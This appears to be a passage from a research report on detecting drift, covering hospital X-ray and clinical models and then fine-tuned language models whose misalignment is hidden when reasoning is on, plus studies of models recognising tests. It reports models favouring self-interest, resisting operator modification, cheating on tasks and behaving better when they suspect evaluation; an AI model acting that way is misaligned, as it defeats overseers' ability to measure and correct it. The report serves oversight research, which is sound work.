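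The Boston study gives a better idea of how quickly monitoring can detect such a change. Merkow and colleagues combined image appearance, classifier outputs and metadata, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, into one score. They used October to December 2019 as the reference period and set the alarm threshold at 10 without using pandemic data. The score began to climb in mid-March 2020. The study's error counts imply that it passed 10 about 27 days after Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March, by which time almost all of the 30-day window fell after the declaration.

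The monitor raised no false alarms in the 234 windows that ended before the declaration. But the windows overlapped heavily because a new one began every day, and only 69 of them ended after the reference period. Those 69 contain little more than three months of images, including some from the reference period itself, so they provide little evidence of how often the monitor would raise a false alarm over several years.

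The classifier in Boston became worse at some findings and better at others. When the drift score was below 10, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was within its normal range in 71% of windows. Above 10, this fell to 5%, mostly because accuracy had dropped. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but in this case the classifier had improved. An average over all findings can hide such changes. Kore and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual findings responded more to drift than average accuracy did, though the individual results were much noisier.

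The metadata suggested a cause for the enlarged-heart problem. The share of images taken with the beam passing through the patient from front to back rose from under 20% in the early images to above 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in such images, which makes it harder to judge whether it really is enlarged.

### Choosing the reference period

Kore and colleagues' reference window moves forward with time, staying about two months behind the recent window. Their monitor therefore responds to the beginning and end of a wave, but stops signalling drift once a new situation has lasted a few months, even if nobody has tested the classifier on the new kind of patient.

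Merkow and colleagues kept the reference fixed, and their score stayed high from spring 2020 until the study ended in mid-2021. The high score was a useful reminder that the classifier was working outside the conditions in which its accuracy was known, but a score that is always high cannot reveal a second change. The score returned to its normal range when they used October to December 2020 as the reference period instead. They recommend switching only after an audit has confirmed that the classifier works on the new patients, since switching without one removes the warning even if the classifier is failing.

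Seasons make it harder to choose a reference window. Suppose the average pneumonia score is 8% every July and 14% every January. A reference window from July would then cause an alarm every January. A reference covering the whole year avoids this, but its normal range is so wide that a summer outbreak with an average of 13% would go unnoticed. Comparing each July with earlier Julys solves both problems, but requires years of records, during which the hospital may replace its scanners. The Boston reference covered only one autumn, but the score was still high the following autumn, so the season can't explain the whole shift.

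The monitor detected some changes in the patient mix more easily than others. In Mississauga, it raised an alarm when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The younger group made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% nearly doubled its share, to about 11%, while replacing 30% raised the older group's share from 62% to about 73%. The younger group's larger relative increase may explain part of the difference, but Kore and colleagues found the opposite pattern for inpatients and outpatients, where the monitor was more sensitive to an increase in the larger group.

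Monitoring departments separately also helps. In Boston, the emergency room's score rose and stayed high. One outpatient operating room took fewer images, then none for 50 days, and resumed imaging without lasting drift. A score for the whole hospital would have hidden this difference.

Equipment can affect a classifier's output as much as patients do. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting separate alarm thresholds for three types of breast-imaging machine reduced the number of examinations an AI system flagged by nearly a third. A hospital that replaces a machine may therefore need a new threshold for the classifier and a new reference window for the monitor.

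### Harmless changes and invisible failures

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Its classifier finds 80 of these cases and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 patients. The hospital then buys a scanner that produces brighter images. The image monitor correctly detects the change and raises an alarm. But overall brightness doesn't affect the classifier, so it still finds 80 cases and wrongly flags 90 patients.

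Suppose another classifier predicts from an X-ray which patients will need a ventilator. It flags 100 patients a month, of whom 60 go on to need one. A new drug then halves that number to 30. The X-rays look the same and the classifier still flags 100 patients, so neither the image monitor nor the output monitor detects a change. The share of correct warnings has fallen from 60% to 30% because the relation between the images and the outcome has changed.

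*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the changes a monitor detects are the harmful ones. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that have no effect on the final layer, which left all 18 outputs unchanged. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs in none. In a follow-up with two other networks, they made small internal changes that shifted the outputs. The four larger shifts set off the output monitor and made the predicted probabilities less accurate, but the internal monitor missed them all.

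They also applied 30 image changes, such as blurring and rotation, to the first two classifiers. The internal monitor detected 97% of them and the output monitor 52%. On unchanged images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests per classifier, so a difference in false alarm rates doesn't explain the gap. The shift in output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate the probabilities became, but an internal measure best predicted the loss in AUROC. The changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance. Still, the experiment shows why an alarm should identify which numbers moved, because a change in internal numbers alone is a reason to check the scanner, while a change in outputs is a reason to check the predictions.

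### Waiting for the diagnosis

Confirming whether accuracy has fallen requires correct diagnoses, which often arrive late. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks, so nobody can fully score its predictions until two weeks have passed. The wait is far longer in breast screening, because a missed cancer may become apparent only years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the inputs had shifted enough that they had to adjust its threshold without waiting another 39 months for follow-up.

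Subasri and colleagues therefore monitored the model's outputs, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave. An upgraded blood test for heart damage caused no detectable shift at two hospitals. At another hospital, shifts appeared when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. After one of these shifts, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Like the real coding sessions in the audit described earlier, hospital records reflect changes in how people work as well as changes in what the monitor is meant to measure.

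*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers letting AI report normal X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist. Hospitals would then have no radiologist's report to check the AI against, so the paper suggests having radiologists re-read a random selection. Suppose the AI misses disease in 0.5% of the images it calls normal, and drift doubles this to 1%. By the formula used earlier for server faults, radiologists would have to re-read about 4,700 images from before the change and 4,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A hospital that re-reads 2,000 a year would need more than two years after the change to reach the second 4,700.

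Labels can mislead even when they arrive quickly. Kore and colleagues used an automatic language tool to extract labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists write could look like a change in the classifier. The 14 findings also didn't include COVID-19. The stable AUROC therefore shows that the classifier still ranked images about equally well on the old findings, but not that it was adequate for patients with a new disease.

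### Run counts and new scanners at the Mayo Clinic

Monitoring in everyday practice is often simpler than in these studies. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team bases its normal limits for the number of runs on counts from previous years, and its limits for image settings and patient characteristics on the data used to develop each algorithm. A new scanner model also triggers an alert.

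The weekly counts of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the IT systems had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. A monitor that compares new images with old ones can miss this kind of failure because no new images arrive.

Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing to produce any output for scans from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. Only an annual review of all the cases revealed that the cause was larger images and thinner slices. Without the algorithm's outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. A computer can count missing outputs, but the clinic still depends largely on staff to notice and report wrong ones. *Federated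 artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes radiology monitoring in general as mostly manual and reactive.

### What US regulators ask of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. Its general rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an incident that anyone traces to the software. The agency has mostly made recommendations and asked questions about drift itself. Merkow and colleagues overstate its position when they write that it mandates adaptive oversight. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a move towards detailed recommendations that cover a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring. In the request it discusses, the FDA asked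 which performance measures and time periods manufacturers use, and how they evaluate devices in real use.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and again asked for views on monitoring after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform in use, and in December it commissioned a system to do so. A central system could compare the same device across many hospitals, which would help to distinguish a fault in the device from a change in one hospital's patients.

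## Harmful fine-tuning that a reasoning model's answers did not show

The hospital monitors sometimes missed a failure because the numbers they tracked had not changed. A safety test can also miss a change in a model if it is run with a setting that keeps the change out of the model's answers. One such setting is reasoning, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. Operators often shorten it or switch it off to save time and money. Kaplan, whose null tests appeared in the first section, demonstrated the problem in October 2026 by training a model on bad medical advice.

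The experiment relies on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material from one narrow area makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and its output then included claims that AI should enslave humanity. A company could accidentally cause a milder version by fine-tuning a model on its own data.

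Kaplan rejects asking the model whether it has changed, because the altered weights also produce its description of itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) is more encouraging, since versions of GPT-4.1 that had become harmful also rated themselves as more harmful. After corrective training, however, the smaller versions' ratings fell while their answers remained more harmful than those ratings implied, so a tester who relied on the ratings would have thought the problem was fixed.

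### Measured doses of bad advice

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Every medical fine-tune used the same 6,000 questions, with correct answers to some and subtly harmful answers to the rest. The harmful share, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Kaplan measured drift mainly against the 0% fine-tune, which was trained only on correct medical advice, rather than against the original model. Even correct advice changed the models: it lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points and Qwen's, with reasoning off, by 31 points. Measuring drift from the original model would have counted these drops as effects of the harmful advice.

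The test had three parts. Thirty questions on self-interest asked whether the model would take resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. Thirty more asked whether it would accept its operator stopping or modifying it. Each of these questions came in six paraphrases, which gave 180 probes per trait. The third part was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate language model classified each reply as aligned or not, and hedged answers counted as not aligned.

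Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven traits. In that run, fully harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. The largest of seven measured changes is likely to be partly luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, where self-interest fell by 12 points.

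### Where the noise comes from

To separate the classifier's noise from the model's, Kaplan had the classifier score the same 600 replies twice. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Kaplan then compared two sets of replies from one unchanged model to see how much the model itself varied. In six comparisons on self-interest, the classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the variance and the models' randomness 73% to 96%. Removing even 16% of the variance would narrow the confidence interval by only 8%, so money is better spent on more questions than on a better classifier.

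Kaplan (2026) had found much the same in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested whether cheaper ways of running a model made its answers worse. The language model that graded the answers contributed 8% of the variance.

Scoring replies twice doesn't reveal errors that the classifier makes consistently. Kaplan argues that these errors cancel out when the same classifier scores the model before and after a change. They do if they add the same amount to both scores, but not if the classifier misses a fixed share of harmful answers. On held-out medical questions, it recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. A measured rate of 54% therefore suggests a true rate of about 70%, and differences between models look nearly a quarter smaller than they are.

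Because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree, Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Each resample consisted of 30 questions drawn at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and all the replies to each question drawn. Kaplan recalculated the drift for 10,000 resamples and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the noisiest comparison, the variance was three times what it would have been with independent replies, so 360 replies were only about as informative as 120 independent ones.

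The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true change is exactly that large, the test detects it only half the time, because the measurement is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings the total to 2.8. For a 95% detection rate, the minimum is 1.29 times as large.

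On self-interest, the smallest drift that 30 questions could detect was between about 3 and 11 points, depending largely on how often the model gives the aligned answer. Qwen with reasoning gives it about 95% of the time, so the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Llama gives it 63% of the time, which makes the variance 0.23, so it needs almost five times as many independent answers for the same precision. For the 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

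### One point with reasoning on, thirty with it off

The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell, in percentage points, compared with the 0% fine-tune.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

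With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected by training data that was 75% harmful. Drift became detectable only at 90%, the next proportion Kaplan tried. With reasoning off, the same weights had drifted by 30.4 points at 75%. The 4.7-point fall at 25% was too small for the test to distinguish from noise.

The result was similar on medical questions outside the training data. The 75% fine-tune gave harmful answers to 42% of them with reasoning off and 2% with it on. Training on financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, which drifted 41 points on self-interest when the advice was risky instead of prudent.

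Asking more questions would have been an inefficient way to find the hidden drift. At the precision Kaplan achieved, fewer than ten questions should be enough to detect a 30-point fall with reasoning off, but detecting a 1.2-point fall with reasoning on would take more than 200, even if that fall was real.

### How much drift a null result allows

With each null result, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the 75% fine-tune with reasoning on, the interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so the bound is ±2.9. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a fall of more than 2.9 points and the other a rise of more than 2.9.

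For the 25% fine-tune with reasoning off, the interval runs from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3, and the bound is ±9.2. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the one at 75% is good evidence that the answers barely changed.

Even the ±2.9 bound is too narrow, because it leaves out differences between servers. Kaplan tested the 75% and 0% fine-tunes on different rented servers, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Including this variation could raise the bound to about 6 points, which is outside the ±5 that Kaplan uses as a reference for "no effect". Kaplan had not set that ±5 as a criterion in advance.

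The size of the hidden drift is also uncertain. Two later experiments tested the same 75% fine-tune without reasoning, on the same questions, and measured falls of 20.9 and 22.9 points instead of 30.4. The average of the three is about 25 points, still far more than the test detected with reasoning on.

### A few sentences of reasoning, or a row of dots

To find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift, Kaplan let Qwen reason for a limited number of tokens, then inserted the end-of-reasoning marker to force an answer. The table again shows the fall in aligned answers on self-interest, in points.

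| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful | 20.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 100% harmful | 39.8 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 16.9 |

At the 75% dose, a 256-token limit hid about four-fifths of the drift, although 87% of those runs reached the limit before Qwen had finished reasoning.

The 4.4-point fall with 4,096 tokens was detectable, but Kaplan had detected no change in the main experiment. The difference may come from how Kaplan treated unfinished replies. In the main experiment, when Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. Drift seemed to be greater in the longest reasoning, so discarding it could have made the model look better, though the evidence for this is weak.

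The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before finishing a reply. The 0% fine-tune had at least one unfinished attempt on 30% of the probes, and the 100% fine-tune did on 40%. Counting unfinished replies would have revealed, without any classifier, that someone had changed the model, but it would not have distinguished good training data from bad.

Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering" repeated. At the 75% dose, the drift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 with Qwen's own reasoning. Filler seemed to hide nearly half as much of the drift as real reasoning did. However, the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data. Kaplan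 had earlier tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto as filler, but set that attempt aside because most of the answers were then about the trip.

Kaplan ran the classifier on the end of Qwen's reasoning to check whether the model was reaching a selfish choice and then writing an acceptable answer, a pattern MacDiarmid and colleagues had found in another misaligned model in 2025. Only 6 of 349 replies at the 75% dose showed this pattern. At 100%, the opposite was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. A monitor that read only the reasoning would probably have missed those.

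### Reading the model's internal state

Someone with access to a model's weights can also look for drift in its internal activations. For each trait, Kaplan used published code to find a direction in those activations that separates replies showing the trait from replies that do not, then measured how far a fine-tuned model had moved in that direction.

Qwen's reading for power-seeking rose with the dose. At 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% harmful, it reached 20%, 49%, 71% and 94% of the shift seen at 100%. The drift in the answers with reasoning off matched this, also reaching 71% of its full size at the 75% dose. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off too, which makes the agreement less surprising. Two fine-tunes on identical data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift, so the reading at the 25% dose was barely above the noise from training.

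The bigger problem is that harmless training also changes the readings. Training on correct medical advice did not make Qwen's answers more self-interested, but it shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice. An alarm that compared each fine-tuned model with the original would therefore go off even if a company had trained only on good advice. To interpret the reading, the company would need to compare it with the reading from a second fine-tune of the same size on harmless data. Badea and colleagues found a similar problem in X-ray classifiers, whose internal numbers could change while their outputs stayed the same.

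### Why reasoning might hide the drift

Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. One is a mismatch between training and testing. The training examples went straight from question to answer, so they may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Any reasoning phase, even one that is just a row of dots, may return it to behaviour that the training barely changed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, provide some indirect support. They found that the format of the training data strongly affects emergent misalignment, and that models misbehave more on prompts whose internal representations are closer to those of the training data.

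Another possibility is that reasoning can bring back the effects of the developer's original safety training. That would explain why Qwen's own reasoning hid more drift than filler did, and why the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers.

The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning made every version of Qwen more aligned, including the 0% fine-tune, which left less room for differences to show. Kaplan considers 30 points far too large a difference for a ceiling to explain, but a ceiling could explain more than half of it. With reasoning off, the 75% fine-tune lowered the share of aligned answers from 87.8% to 57.4%, which cuts the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, the 0% fine-tune gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time. Cutting those odds by the same factor would lower the share to 84%, a fall of about 12 points. Kaplan measured a fall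 of only 1.2 points, so something else must account for the gap of about 11 points.

Fine-tuning Qwen on the same answers with reasoning included would test the mismatch explanation. If the drift then appeared with reasoning on, the format of the original training data would be the likely reason it had not appeared before, and companies that train on written-out reasoning could not rely on this protection.

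Nobody knows whether the effect is as strong in larger models. In 2025, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. But they used only fully correct and fully harmful data, and Kaplan's model also misbehaved with reasoning on when all its training data was harmful. Kaplan also used a dataset designed to cause drift, and mostly trained only one model for each proportion of harmful data. An ordinary update from a provider might cause less drift, or drift that still appears with reasoning on.

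Testers should run the probes with reasoning both on and off, where the provider allows it, and report the token limit and what happened to unfinished replies. A result with reasoning on applies only to that setting. A provider can change the default amount of reasoning without retraining the model, as the Claude Code episode showed.

### Rates below one per cent

Kaplan's harmful fine-tunes produced large changes, but published studies of emergent misalignment in open models often report rates below 1%. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. By the formula used earlier for server faults, the number of independent replies needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting this is

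$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.004\times0.996 + 0.009\times0.991)}{(0.009-0.004)^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

With 4,000 replies from each version, a tester would expect about 16 misaligned answers before the update and 36 after it. With 500 replies from each, the tester would expect 2 and 4.5, which are too close to tell apart.

Replies to the same question are not independent, so the required number is higher. If the variance is three times as large, as in Kaplan's noisiest comparison, a tester needs about 12,000 replies. Betley and colleagues' best-known evaluation used only eight questions, and no number of replies to those eight can show how often the model would misbehave on other questions.

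Often a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. It explains why confirming the false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 in the section on planted triggers took about 300,000 clean inputs with no alarms.

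Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the bad advice itself. The classifier then flagged none of Qwen's answers to 194 new medical questions as harmful. By the rule of three, Qwen's true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3/194, or 1.5%. The classifier catches only 77% of harmful answers, which raises that limit to about 2%. The limit does not cover another 46 questions on which Qwen ran out of tokens.

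The trials have to be independent here too. A tester might ask 30 questions ten times each and see no failures. If a model that fails on a question does so every time, those 300 answers count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10% (3/30) rather than 1% (3/300).

### Models that recognise the test

Two language models rated how likely each of Kaplan's probes was to come from a test instead of a real user, and the ratings averaged 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the probes may underestimate its drift.

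Across the 30 self-interest questions, Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers drifted. But with 30 questions, the true correlation could still be as large as about 0.36 in either direction. Nearly all the questions may also have looked so test-like that the differences between them hardly mattered, and Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison.

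Kaplan also counted how often Qwen's reasoning mentioned being in a test. It did so on 11% to 15% of the probes for the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes, and on 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges. The model's behaviour did not drift with that prompt. Kaplan takes this as some reassurance that recognising the test did not shape the results. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would also show no drift, so the finding could equally mean that recognising the test did shape them.

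The concern is much greater with the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release, and warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

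That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, whether or not this changed what it did. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal state to try to measure something closer to the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

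Running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test can show whether that statement changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

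Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, cheating fell by 46 points when the prompts announced a test and by 23 points when they did not. If the result holds up, half of the apparent improvement on the announced tests would come from the newer model responding to the announcement. This would be a serious problem for anyone comparing model versions, because a model could appear safer on obviously artificial probes when it had only become better at recognising that it was being monitored.

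A null test can't detect this, because both samples come from the same model answering the same recognisable questions. Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays recent conversations with a new model, and combining them with internal readings. The experiment did not test either defence against a model that hides its drift on purpose.
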